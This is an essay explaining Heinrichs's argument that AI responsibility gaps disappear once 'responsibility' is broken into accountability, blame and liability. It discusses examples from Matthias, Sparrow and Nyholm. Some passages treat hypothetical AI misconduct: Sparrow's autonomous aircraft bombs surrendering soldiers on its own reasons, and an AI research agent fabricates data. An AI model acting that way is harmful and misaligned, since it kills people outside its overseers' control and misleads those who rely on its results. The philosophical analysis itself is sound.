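# Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs on why assigning responsibility won't solve AI's moral problems

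## Heinrichs and the dispute over who answers for what AI does

Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs is a philosopher at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in Germany, who works on the ethics of neuroscience and artificial intelligence. His article "Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence" appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2022. It contributes to a dispute, then almost twenty years old, about responsibility gaps, which are cases where an AI system causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible. Philosophers mostly argue over whether such gaps exist and, if they do, how to fill them. Heinrichs thinks there is a more basic problem with the word "responsibility" itself.

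Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs works in the neuroethics and AI ethics group at Jülich's institute for brain and behaviour (INM-7) and also teaches at RWTH Aachen, a nearby technical university. The group studies ethical problems within brain research and the acceptable use of new technologies, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Neuroethics and Ethics in AI*. A different philosopher, Bert Heinrichs, leads the group. Bert Heinrichs is a professor of ethics, according to the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Bert Heinrichs*, and wrote with Simon Eickhoff the paper "Your evidence?" on medical diagnosis.

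Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs and Bert Heinrichs have written together, which makes them easier to confuse. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists among Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs's books *Neuroethik* (2019), an introduction to neuroethics, and *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), on the philosophy of AI. He wrote the second with Bert Heinrichs and Markus Rüther, as Lange and Ismailova (2024) note in their review, *Heinrichs, Bert; Heinrichs, Jan-Hendrik; Rüther, Markus*. He also edited *Neuro-ProsthEthics* (2024), on the ethics of technologies that support or partly carry out human thinking, with Beck and Friedrich. *Verantwortungsvolle Forschung* (2026), on responsible research, appears to be another joint book, since PhilPeople also lists it under Bert Heinrichs's name.

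### Machines that nobody controls

The phrase "responsibility gap" probably comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004) by Andreas Matthias, a programmer who moved into robot ethics. John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, called it "an obscure article in an obscure journal" in The Irish Times (2023), though by then researchers were seriously debating it.

The argument starts from the widely accepted principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, this principle divides responsibility clearly between the manufacturer and the operator. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, usually in a manual, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for whatever it does within that specification. If the machine does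 something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias applies this even to candles. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle in the normal way is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

Sometimes harm occurs and nobody is at fault. A NASA technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle drops into a hole. Society treats this as an accident and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Matthias accepts that such cases are not new, but claims that learning machines produce them in growing numbers because of how these machines have to work.

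Suppose the Mars vehicle now has a program that stores images of the ground it has crossed, estimates how hard each crossing was, and steers around similar ground later. It falls into a hole again, this time without a command from the technician. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the fatal decision drew on data the vehicle collected only after landing. In another case, an adaptive lift in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive loses money by missing a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted what the lift would do that morning. Matthias also describes a robot pet that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child.

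In the lung-cancer example, a program examines biopsy images in places that have no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this leaves it more prone to false alarms, which can do a patient serious emotional and financial harm. A human expert can't check every diagnosis, because the program is meant for places that don't have one.

These cases reflect changes in how software is made. In a conventional program, a person writes every instruction, so any error is a person's and someone can find the faulty line. People can still inspect expert systems, which reason from explicit rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people can only feed it test inputs and observe the results. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, so mistakes are part of the method, and it keeps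 learning while in use. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the code. As Matthias puts it, the programmer goes "from coder to creator of software organisms", and control passes gradually to the machine and its surroundings.

Society must then choose between giving up such machines and living with responsibility gaps. Matthias thinks giving them up is unrealistic, since tasks like traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can verify. Human supervision will often fail too, because the machine has information the supervisor lacks or reacts faster than any supervisor could. Moral practice and the law will therefore have to adapt, though he doesn't propose how in the article.

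Matthias's argument has a weakness that shows in a footnote, where he grants that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it seems closer to the main one. Even if nobody controlled a particular bad output, someone may have controlled the decision to sell or install the machine, and much of Heinrichs's case rests on that difference. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together unless he needs to distinguish them. Heinrichs objects to this sort of use of the word "responsibility".

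### A war crime with no one to try

Loss of control leads to a much harsher conclusion when the machine is a weapon. In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. Neither a targeting error nor confused orders caused the attack. The machine had reasons for it. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may have wanted to frighten the enemy or avenge robot comrades. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

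Sparrow uses "autonomous" to describe a weapon that does more than find its own way after launch, as a missile can. The machine in his example acts on internal states that work like beliefs and desires, and it revises them through experience. He leaves open whether any machine will ever be autonomous in the full human sense. He accepts what engineers and futurists say about autonomy for the sake of argument and works out what follows from it.

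The first premise, which applies to war in general, is that killing can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths. Sparrow treats this as one of the requirements of *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct during a war, or as something those requirements presuppose. He argues that killing people when no one will answer for the decision treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are owed an explanation of who decided and why. Responsibility also matters in practice because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify anyone responsible, and wars would become worse as a result. Individual accidents do not violate this condition, but a type of weapon does if, by its nature, it typically leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills. Sparrow suggests this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

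The next candidate is the programmer. Blaming the design team would be fair if it had been negligent, but it need not have been. The makers may have told the military that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case those who send it into battle take on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can by definition make choices that its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Holding the designers responsible for those choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

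The commanding officer is a better candidate, and the one armed forces prefer. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and answers for the deaths if they do. The robot could be treated the same way, as an erratic shell. Sparrow replies that this conflicts with the reasons for building smart weapons, which are supposed to be more reliable than dumb ones. Smart weapons also differ in that they select their own targets. The officer's orders influence the machine's actions without determining them, and as the machine becomes more autonomous, it eventually becomes unfair to make the officer answer for its choices.

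The argument depends most on this step, which is also its weakest. Sparrow does not say where the point lies, and admits that the sense in which the weapon "could" attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious". If "could" means only that nobody can reliably predict what the weapon will do, the artillery rule seems to apply and the officer is responsible after all. If it means something closer to free choice, the reader needs a reason to believe that a machine could have it.

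That leaves the machine. Anyone who is morally responsible can fittingly be praised or blamed, and so rewarded or punished. Sparrow assumes that punishment requires suffering. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would therefore be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved people as human suffering does, so that anyone who discovered it had been innocent would feel they had done it a serious wrong. But such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it into battle to spare soldiers, one of the main reasons for building it, would still put a person at risk.

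Sparrow compares the result to the use of child soldiers. Children act too independently for their commanders to control them, but they don't understand the morality of their actions well enough to be fit subjects of punishment. Autonomous weapons likewise seem likely to become too independent to count as tools without being developed enough to count as moral agents, and it is hard to picture them developing that far.

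Sparrow thinks an army could avoid all this for a while by requiring a human to approve each attack. But battles are speeding up, enemies can jam the radio link between the weapon and its overseer, and once one country fields weapons that need no approval, its rivals will want them too. Besides, a pilot who makes the final decision based on an AI's reading of the radar already depends on decisions that no human made.

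So an army must either unfairly hold the officer responsible for things outside the officer's control or hold nobody responsible, which is unfair to the dead. Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. He exempts weapons already in use in 2007 because they still resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats *Killer Robots* as the fullest version of the wider objection that military robots leave "no appropriate subject of punishment".

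In 2016 Danaher described a related problem, the retribution gap. When a robot does harm, people still want to punish a culpable wrongdoer, but there may be no agent who fits that description. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* distinguishes this from the responsibility gap proper, which is a lack of people who are responsible, whether or not anyone wants retribution.

### Building machines that engineers can trace

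Matthias wants to keep the machines and change the practice of holding people responsible, whereas Sparrow would rather give up the machines. Heinrichs also discusses a third, much less drastic response, which comes from industry. According to both the British standard for robots and robotic devices and the ethics guidelines of the IEEE, an international association of engineers, people cannot always predict or control AI-based systems, and this opens a gap between what engineers and users can answer for and what the systems do. The proposed remedy is for engineers to build systems whose behaviour they can predict or, failing that, reconstruct afterwards.

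Heinrichs observes that such guidance protects manufacturers and engineers from blame and legal liability as well as helping users. That is a reason to read it with some care, though it doesn't make the advice bad. Investigators do better with a record of what a system did than without one. But a record helps them reconstruct events, and only prediction helps with the problem Matthias raised. On that account, control depends on what a person knows when acting. A perfect log of how the lift stranded the executive gives nobody control over that morning's events, although it may give the manufacturer a reason to change the lift before the next incident.

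### Where Heinrichs enters

The worry is older than AI. Heinrichs points to automated looms and railways, which led courts to move from strict liability (paying for harm whether or not one was careless) towards negligence, and to the car, which led to laws requiring owners to carry insurance or prove they could pay. The practice of assigning responsibility keeps falling out of step with technology because work in large institutions makes it hard to trace an outcome to one person, and because technical systems increasingly shape what people do and the results. AI is an extreme case of both, since many people in different organisations build, train, sell and use each system.

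Heinrichs therefore agrees with Matthias and Sparrow that the existing practice of assigning responsibility does not settle these cases, but disagrees about why. In his view, "responsibility" is a bundle term that covers several distinct moral relations between agents, such as duties, claims, liability and blame, and ethicists should work with those relations directly. He argues that the gaps then close, because they appear only if one treats the AI system as a pseudo-agent, something that authors actions but cannot stand in the moral relations that agents do.

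Heinrichs limits the claim to learning systems of narrow or at most moderate generality. Such a system may outperform every human at a few tasks, but it typically cannot transfer its skill to other tasks, and it depends heavily on people for its design, training and validation. Heinrichs calls it a support system for human action. Close support systems need constant human input, and Heinrichs's example in 2022 was the language model. Distant ones run for long stretches without human intervention, such as an image-recognition system that takes its pictures directly from automatic sensors. The distinction depends on how people use a system, so the same model could be close in one setting and distant in another.

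The argument does not cover systems that generalise as well as humans. Heinrichs thinks people will probably have to treat those as genuine authors of actions, in which case they stop being support systems and need a different account. This makes the killer robot a difficult case. Heinrichs classes it as a distant support system, something people use, but Sparrow described a machine that forms its own beliefs and might bomb prisoners out of revenge. A reader who takes that description literally may doubt that the robot is a support system.

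## What the word "responsibility" bundles together

Heinrichs starts with the word's origins. The first philosophers to use "responsibility" or its near-synonym "accountability", among them Thomas Reid and Immanuel Kant, were thinking of a person who must explain their actions to someone else, as a defendant answers to a judge. In this dialogical model, one person asks, the other answers, and everybody knows who has which role. Heinrichs thinks the word still works for the rough task of finding out who owes reasons to whom.

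Even a courtroom involves more than one moral relation. The two people recognise each other as able to give and weigh reasons. The defendant may owe a justification and perhaps repayment, and each can make claims on the other. Ethics has a separate term for each of these. Heinrichs objects that people who ask who is responsible for an AI system take a word suited to a conversation between two people and apply it to a situation with many people and a machine.

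A biased hiring tool makes the differences easier to see. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues imagine a human resources manager called Herbert, whose company uses an automated system to rank applicants. The system ranks April, a Black woman, last and drops her from the process, perhaps because of her race and gender. If Herbert had rejected April for those reasons himself, people could blame him and she could take legal action, but when the system rejects her, it can look as if nobody excluded her.

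Heinrichs combines the questions one might ask about such a case into one with six parts: in what way is who responsible for what, to whom, by what norm, and for whose sake? One possible answer is that the tool's maker owes April compensation under discrimination law for selling a system it had not tested. Another, which could be true at the same time, is that Herbert owes April an explanation for relying on the system.

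Heinrichs works through only the first three parts. Each has a standard answer that fits the dialogical model, and the answers people give about AI depart from it. Omitting the other three is a weakness because it leaves out April, who appears only under "to whom" and "for whose sake".

### Giving reasons, taking blame and paying

Sometimes "responsible for" only means "the cause of", as when rain is responsible for a wet road. Heinrichs sets this use aside and lists five moral ones. The article concentrates on the three that concern what someone has already done, which are accountability, praise- or blameworthiness, and liability. The other two, obligation and virtue, concern what someone should do or be.

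Accountability means being able, and being expected, to give reasons that justify one's past actions. Heinrichs treats it as the standard meaning of "responsible" because blame and liability depend on it. If Herbert turned April down himself, she can ask him why, and he might say that the job requires a licence she doesn't have. April can dispute that by appealing to rules they both accept. If Herbert instead described his blood sugar and the state of his neurons that morning, he might be accurate, but he would not have addressed whether he was right to reject her. Heinrichs calls asking for and giving reasons the "entrance ticket" to every interaction that follows rules.

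Blame is partly meant to correct behaviour, so it makes sense only if the person can change their conduct for reasons, as Herbert can if he comes to see that he treated April unfairly. Heinrichs distinguishes this from changing in response to reward and punishment, which a creature can do without grasping any reason. Engineers could penalise the hiring tool for every biased ranking, and the rankings might improve, but the tool would not be changing for reasons, so blaming it would only give the blamer an outlet for anger.

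Liability means being expected to compensate, apologise or accept a penalty. The connection with reasons is looser here, but Heinrichs thinks it holds, because a liable agent must have at least a minimal grasp of the norm it broke. Otherwise the norm could never have been a reason for it to act differently. Heinrichs accepts that people can still be liable, legally and even morally, after doing everything they were obliged to do, so Herbert's company might owe April money even if it had tested the tool with care.

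Other writers divide the subject differently. Baum and colleagues use "accountability" for roughly what Heinrichs calls blameworthiness. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, groups the authorship of actions with liability, and adds a duty of care and an obligation to justify oneself. Buddeberg finds that discussions of AI concentrate on authorship and liability, give some attention to justification, and neglect the duty of care. Heinrichs's analysis has the same emphasis at this stage, though many of the questions he later recommends are about duties.

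Much of this depends on the distinction between conditioning and reasons. Sarma (2026) defends a similar distinction in *Agency and Architectural Limits* by looking at how companies train language models. People rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those rankings as a single number, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high numbers. Accuracy, politeness and safety all end up on one scale. Sarma argues that anything governed by norms must treat some acts as forbidden whatever the gain and be able to halt when it is about to commit one, and that a system that only maximises a score can do neither.

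That argument relies on a hasty inference from how a system is trained to what the training produces. Natural selection also favours a single quantity, reproductive success, yet it produced people who keep promises even when doing so is against their interests. Heinrichs's version doesn't depend on any such claim about architecture, but he gives no test for telling a system that responds to reasons from one that has merely learned to behave as if it did.

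### Why an explanation is not a justification

The industry advice to build traceable systems is also the core idea of explainable AI. This field sometimes uses another system to do the tracing, and that system is often just as opaque. Heinrichs thinks anyone who hopes to make AI accountable this way faces a dilemma.

Suppose a trace shows that the hiring tool marked April down for her postcode and hobbies, which were correlated with rejection in the training data. If we read the trace only as an account of causes, it explains how her ranking came about but offers nothing that could justify it. The tool is then "responsible" only in the sense of being a cause, as rain can be.

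One can also read the trace as part of an answer to the question April cares about, which is why anyone thought it acceptable to treat her like this. The engineers have to explain why they trained the system on these data and accepted outputs like this one during training, and the company has to explain why it used the tool for this purpose. Because they have to answer these questions, they are accountable rather than the tool.

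Heinrichs still sees a use for traces, since people who run a system can cite them to justify keeping it, changing it or shutting it down. Baum and colleagues reach a compatible view from the opposite direction, arguing that a human should often make the final decision and can be responsible for it only if an explanation of the system's recommendation is available. Without an explanation, Herbert would have little basis for deciding when he and the tool disagreed about April.

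The claim that a trace gives only causes is easier to challenge. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by the system's own practical reasons. They start from the claim that people use these systems because they work so well. If they are right, a trace might include a reason, but it wouldn't follow that the tool is accountable. Prejudice could be Herbert's reason for rejecting April, and it would explain what he did without justifying it. He is accountable because April can challenge him on it and he can defend himself or back down.

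The point is less obvious than it was in early 2022, because language models can now reply when someone challenges them. But a fluent reply may not be an account of anything. Sarma discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it had said yes.

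### Why a compensation fund is only a borderline case

Under another proposal, the producers, distributors and users of AI systems would pay into a common fund, which would compensate people for damage and possibly cover fines. Heinrichs calls this a borderline case of liability. It is purely legal and very narrow. April might get her lost wages, but nobody would have to apologise to her or fix the tool. The contributors are also connected only by some involvement with the product. They don't act together, have no common plan and don't think of themselves as one body.

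Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, similarly worries that many people would find compulsory insurance or a tax on self-driving cars insufficient if they wanted to see someone punished. Heinrichs thinks "responsibility" is the wrong word for such schemes, though he does not think they are bad. But his point about behaviour depends on how the fund works. If companies had to pay more after every justified complaint, they would have a good reason to test their tools.

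### Who answers

The standard answer to "who is responsible?" is a person one can talk to. Heinrichs links this to attributability, which means being a subject to whom others can correctly ascribe moral properties such as motives or virtues. A person has these properties whether or not anyone ascribes them, so Herbert can be prejudiced even if nobody notices. An algorithm's moral properties, by contrast, belong to the combination of its design, use and purpose. If researchers ran the same hiring tool on old applications to find out whom a company had unfairly rejected, there would be nothing wrong with its ranking April last.

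Heinrichs thinks the boundary can be blurry, because rationality and openness to reasons come in degrees. The law often sets a threshold of competence, while teachers treat adolescents as growing into accountability. People can therefore dispute whether infants, some animals or AI systems can stand in a given moral relation, and the answer may differ between blame and liability.

Few philosophers seriously propose holding the AI system itself responsible, though novelists have explored the idea since Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872). More of them try to construct a group that could be held responsible. Susanne Beck, a legal scholar, suggests a legal person for robots that would be a "bundling of all the legal responsibilities of the different parties", such as users, sellers and producers. April could then bring one claim without first working out who had made which mistake. According to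 bidt's *Philosophical reflections on AI responsibility*, the European Parliament has called for giving at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of an "electronic person" that would have to compensate for damage. Heinrichs objects that Beck's group, like the contributors to the fund, isn't an agent.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) take the legal idea further in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign to solve practical problems and can split up. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship, hear a claim against it and sell it if the owners don't appear. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it did harm, a court could seize its money.

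Like Heinrichs, they want to take a bundle apart, but they are willing to make something liable that understands no norms. That would get the victims paid, but it looks more like a way of reaching assets than like liability in Heinrichs's sense. The case of the ship supports this reading. Courts allow suits against ships because the owners are hard to reach.

Heinrichs finds Nyholm's account the most convincing. Nyholm distinguishes several kinds of agency. The most basic is pursuing a goal while responding to the surroundings, as a robot does when it looks for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket. Some agents also follow rules while they do this, and some do it under a supervisor who can stop them. Responsible agents can also understand criticism and defend or change what they do. A self-driving car follows rules under supervision, but it can't discuss its reasons with anybody.

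Since the car also doesn't choose its own goals, Nyholm describes its agency as collaborative. He compares it to a bank robbery in which a child carries the gun and does most of the work, while an adult plans and supervises. The two act together, but the adult is responsible. With a car, the driver plays the adult's part if they are watching the road and can take over. If the manufacturer monitors the cars and keeps updating them, the engineers more plausibly play that part.

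Nyholm therefore asks who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. Ownership and professional roles matter too. With the hiring tool, Herbert's company sets the goal of filling the post, and the maker largely determines how the tool pursues it. Nyholm finds such divided cases very difficult and doesn't try to settle them. He also accepts that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of a machine altogether.

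Heinrichs agrees that Nyholm leaves little room for responsibility gaps, but credits this to two moves that have nothing to do with the general word "responsibility". He says Nyholm divides responsibility up by asking who is responsible for which aspects of what the car does, and assigns every part to humans. Heinrichs is right about the humans but less accurate about the division, because Nyholm mostly separates the things people are responsible for, and doesn't distinguish accountability from blame or liability the way Heinrichs does. A car or a ranking program also probably can't collaborate with anyone, since it has no idea of a shared project. Heinrichs's argument needs only people who use tools, so it doesn't depend on such collaboration.

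### What they answer for

In everyday speech, a person can be responsible for a car, a child's care or the safety of a workplace. Many philosophers reduce all of these to responsibility for actions. On this view, being responsible for a car means maintaining it, driving it safely and parking it legally. It is less clear whether people are also responsible for the success of their actions, and the answer depends on which moral relation one has in mind. If a manager takes every reasonable precaution and somebody still gets hurt at work, the manager may be liable without being blameworthy.

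The undisputed standard case of responsibility is responsibility for a past action, and Heinrichs thinks the outputs of AI systems are not actions except in a very loose sense. An action rests on a practical reason, which combines a pro-attitude, such as a wish or desire, with a belief about how to achieve it. Herbert wants to fill a post and believes the tool will find good candidates, so he uses it. It may make sense to ascribe beliefs to the tool to predict what it will do, but Heinrichs thinks ascribing desires to it is at best a derivative way of talking.

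Talk of reward in machine learning hides this. A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes, and training adjusts a system to maximise its expected total. The hiring tool might score a point whenever a manager hires someone it ranked near the top. The vocabulary comes from research on animal behaviour and economic choice, where scientists describe organisms as if they maximised a reward or preference function. Such descriptions can be useful, but they leave out most of the psychology. Herbert will be relieved when the post is filled and annoyed if it isn't, and he can wonder whether he is in too much of a hurry. Engineers have built systems that fit the simplified description, but it doesn't follow that those systems have whatever it leaves out.

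More recent evidence makes this harder to apply to language models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them carry out, or at least begin, the one they chose. When the choice was between a task and a version twice as long, the models picked the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetising words, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. Nearly all of them preferred questions that called for the kind of writing they produce when free to write anything. A model's preference for its favourite type of question over its least favourite was typically strong enough to predict that it would choose the favourite 97 times in 100. More capable models also had more consistent preferences.

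Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks. That supports Heinrichs's distinction, because the models evidently don't just choose what earned them reward. But it also weakens his conclusion that such systems have no preferences of their own. How much it does so depends on what counts as a preference. Wang and colleagues mean only a stable disposition to choose and leave aside whether the models feel anything, while Heinrichs thinks choice behaviour is a minor part of having a preference.

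Many philosophers would require less than Heinrichs does. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a wide range of theories imply that language agents (programs built around a language model) can have beliefs and desires. On one such theory, desiring something means having an inner representation of it that plays the right causal role, and language agents store these representations in plain English. Theories that require a humanlike internal structure may imply otherwise.

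None of this applies to the hiring tool, which only ranks people. Nyholm's comparison with small children shows why desires alone would not make a language agent accountable. A toddler who wants a toy acts on a desire but can't yet defend the action with reasons. In *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*, a summary of Heinrichs's article under the same title, Rigley (2022) objects that Heinrichs dismisses the idea that AI could ever be the author of its actions. This objection overlooks Heinrichs's exemption for systems that generalise as well as humans. But Wang and colleagues also gave models free time with web search and a command line, and models that can use free time are very different from close support systems.

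Heinrichs has a further complaint, which he calls probably the most disconcerting: philosophers discuss the machine's outputs as if they were actions, but rarely examine what people did. They ask whether, or to what degree, an engineer, a manager or an officer is responsible for the system. They seldom ask whether the engineer can justify how he trained it, whether the manager is liable for ordering or selling it, or whether the officer is blameworthy for the order to use it. This is a little unfair to Sparrow, who did consider whether a weapon's designers had been negligent, but it seems an accurate description of the usual discussion. It also applies to April. It is hard to say whether Herbert is responsible for the ranking, but much easier to say whether he should have looked at the applications the tool had rejected.

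### The Swiss army knife

Heinrichs sums up his view with a rough analogy. Moral analysis consists of many small jobs, and there are special tools for them, such as "right", "duty", "justification" and "liability". "Responsibility" is a Swiss army knife that packs several of these tools into one casing, the dialogical model, and each tool has to be cut down to fit. When philosophers analyse the word and arrive at "liability responsibility", they have only folded out one blade, which does nothing that plain liability doesn't do. On this view, responsibility gaps are the places the knife can't reach when philosophers keep using it for an unfamiliar job, in this case AI, instead of opening the full toolbox.

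Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, find the word "responsibility" more useful than Heinrichs does. They think that, properly unbundled, it helps people make sense of confusing situations with an unclear number of parties, where ascribing duties and guilt often isn't enough. Heinrichs also wants to unbundle the word, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. April doesn't know who built the tool, who bought it or what anyone owes her, so "who is responsible?" is a reasonable thing for her to ask first. Heinrichs can accept that, because the one use he leaves for the word is finding out who must give reasons to whom. He would object if she, or a philosopher writing about her, expected the answer to settle whether she should get an explanation from Herbert, compensation from his company or an apology from the people who trained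 the tool.

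## Whether the gaps disappear when the word is dropped

Heinrichs applies his full set of tools to Sparrow's killer robot example, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Sparrow asked who is responsible and concluded that nobody is. Heinrichs replaces that question with nine smaller ones about the people involved.

Four of these questions concern the commanding officer's conduct. Does she have a duty to prevent anything done by her troops, or with her equipment, that would amount to a war crime? Is she blameworthy if it happens anyway? Should she feel regret, or blame herself? If she met all her obligations of oversight, does that at least partly excuse her? Heinrichs then asks whether victims or their relatives could still make claims against her. The other questions are about people less directly involved. Is the manufacturer liable if the military unit did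 nothing wrong? Must it warn its customers about unforeseen events? Is it blameworthy for making equipment that is likely to be involved in war crimes? Is a political or military leader blameworthy for giving such equipment to the army?

Heinrichs writes that he has "little doubt that all these questions can be answered" once someone supplies the details of the case. He gives neither the details nor the answers, so the ones below are a reconstruction.

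### One bombing, worked through

Suppose the manufacturer's trials showed that the aircraft occasionally failed to recognise a surrender, and the manufacturer told the defence ministry. The official in charge of buying weapons wanted the aircraft in service quickly and left the warning out of the manual. A commander who has read the manual sends one aircraft to patrol a road, with all the supervision the manual requires. The aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms.

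The commander had a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent war crimes, whether by her troops or through her equipment. She can hardly have had a duty to guarantee that none occurred, since no commander could do that. She took the steps she had reason to take, so she has an excuse and isn't blameworthy for the deaths. She would lose that excuse if she sent out another aircraft the next morning, before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

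The manufacturer met its duty to inform the buyer. Whether it should have sold the aircraft at all is harder to say, and depends on how often the failure occurred and whether human pilots do any better. It might have to pay damages in either case, because liability doesn't always require fault.

The official is blameworthy for keeping a warning from people who needed it. The state owes the relatives of the dead compensation and an explanation that includes what the official did. The commander doesn't owe them compensation, though she may owe them an honest account of her orders.

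Unlike Sparrow's case for excusing the officer, none of these answers depends on whether the aircraft really chose its target. On Heinrichs's approach, the officer answers only for her own choice to send the aircraft.

Heinrichs finds a precedent in Deborah Johnson's work on what engineers owe society. She noted broad agreement that engineers have social responsibilities, but little understanding of what these require. The codes of several engineering societies mostly speak of duties and obligations, so she proposed treating engineers' responsibility as accountability under shared norms. She also specified who owes what to whom, rather than referring only to "engineers" and "the public". Heinrichs agrees with her conclusion, but thinks it would be quicker to start from the duties.

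### An author that cannot answer

Heinrichs argues that the full toolbox would leave a gap if something were the subject of a moral relation but could not stand in it, such as a bearer of obligations that cannot have obligations. This is close to a contradiction, and he thinks the usual arguments for responsibility gaps rely on it. Proponents of these arguments make the aircraft a pseudo-agent. They treat the bombing as the aircraft's own action, which it should therefore answer for, and then point out that it can't answer for anything.

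Heinrichs thinks the gap disappears whether or not the aircraft is a real agent. If it is, it can give reasons, deserve blame and owe compensation, so a court could try it. If it isn't, it has no duties to breach, and only other people have duties concerning it. An engineer can likewise have a duty to inspect a dam, and nobody thinks the dam's inability to apologise creates a responsibility gap.

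The diagnosis fits some versions of the problem well. The philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler, for example, say that the problem arises when systems become advanced enough to count as making decisions, and in that sense as agents, and that the machine's agency then interferes with human control.

Heinrichs's claim that gaps appear *only* with pseudo-agents fits Matthias's example of an adaptive lift less well, and therefore seems too strong. When the lift stranded an executive, the difficulty was that the manufacturer could not have known what it would do that morning. This would be just as true if the lift were completely mindless. Heinrichs can still reply that the manufacturer controlled the decision to sell an unpredictable lift, but that concerns which human actions to examine and has little to do with whether anyone mistook the lift for an agent.

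### When every answer is "no one"

The bombing was easy to analyse because an official had hidden a warning. In the hard case that Himmelreich and Köhler describe, the developers were careful, the testing was diligent, and nobody intended the harm or could have foreseen it. If the bombing had happened like that, the commander, the manufacturer and the official would all be blameless. The answer to each of Heinrichs's separate questions about blame would be "no one", which is what the gap theorists were already saying.

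The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* strengthens this objection. It defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can attribute to anyone and how much someone ought to bear according to robust intuitions. That definition doesn't depend on whether the machine is an agent, so denying that the aircraft is one doesn't remove the mismatch.

Heinrichs's best reply is that "no one is blameworthy" is a good answer. People occasionally die from rare reactions to properly tested medicines, and few conclude that someone must be to blame. The other questions may still have different answers. The manufacturer could be liable without fault, the state could owe the relatives money and an explanation, and the army now has a duty to ground the aircraft until it knows more. On this view, people have a strong intuition that somebody must be to blame because they picture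 the bombing as a deed and look for whoever did it.

Himmelreich and Köhler explain the intuition differently. Volcanoes and meteors harm people without anyone being responsible, and this doesn't trouble us in the same way. But people design, test and deploy AI systems, and some of them benefit, so the harm these systems cause looks much more like harm from other human artefacts. That similarity would give us a reason to expect an answer from someone even if we saw the aircraft as a mere tool.

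Heinrichs's reply still seems right about blame, since benefiting from a device is not a fault. It is less convincing about compensation and explanations. If the law makes nobody liable, the relatives may get nothing, and the survey article lists difficulty in obtaining compensation, apologies or explanations as effects of responsibility gaps. Heinrichs could say that the law ought to make someone liable, but he would then need to explain who and on what grounds, which he doesn't do.

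His method does help where the single word "responsibility" forces a choice between a harsh verdict and a gap. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* argues that if such an agent fabricates data, the human scientist should be held morally responsible, because otherwise nobody would be. It admits that this may seem harsh, since principal investigators don't usually bear full responsibility for their students' misdeeds. Heinrichs's terms avoid the harshness, because they let us say that the scientist owes a correction or retraction in any case but deserves blame only for having been careless.

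### Half-grown agents

Another objection is that two of Heinrichs's claims seem to conflict. He says that anyone who counts as an agent can stand in all the relations that the word "responsibility" covers. But he also says that the abilities these relations require can come in degrees, and that different relations may have different thresholds. If so, something could be enough of an agent for one relation but not for another.

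A child can act without being able to stand in every relation that adults stand in. An eight-year-old who throws a stone at a window wants to hear the glass break and believes the stone will break it, so this is an action by Heinrichs's standard. She can apologise and mean it, but it would be odd to hold her liable for the price of the window. A machine might one day be in the same position, and then becoming an agent would not be enough to make the gaps vanish.

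Heinrichs could answer by drawing the line between agents and tools separately for each relation. The girl would then count as an agent for apologising, but for paying she would count as someone whose parents had a duty to watch her. There is no gap as long as nobody demands from her what she can't give. He would lose his neat split between agents and everything else, but he would keep his method of taking the relations one at a time.

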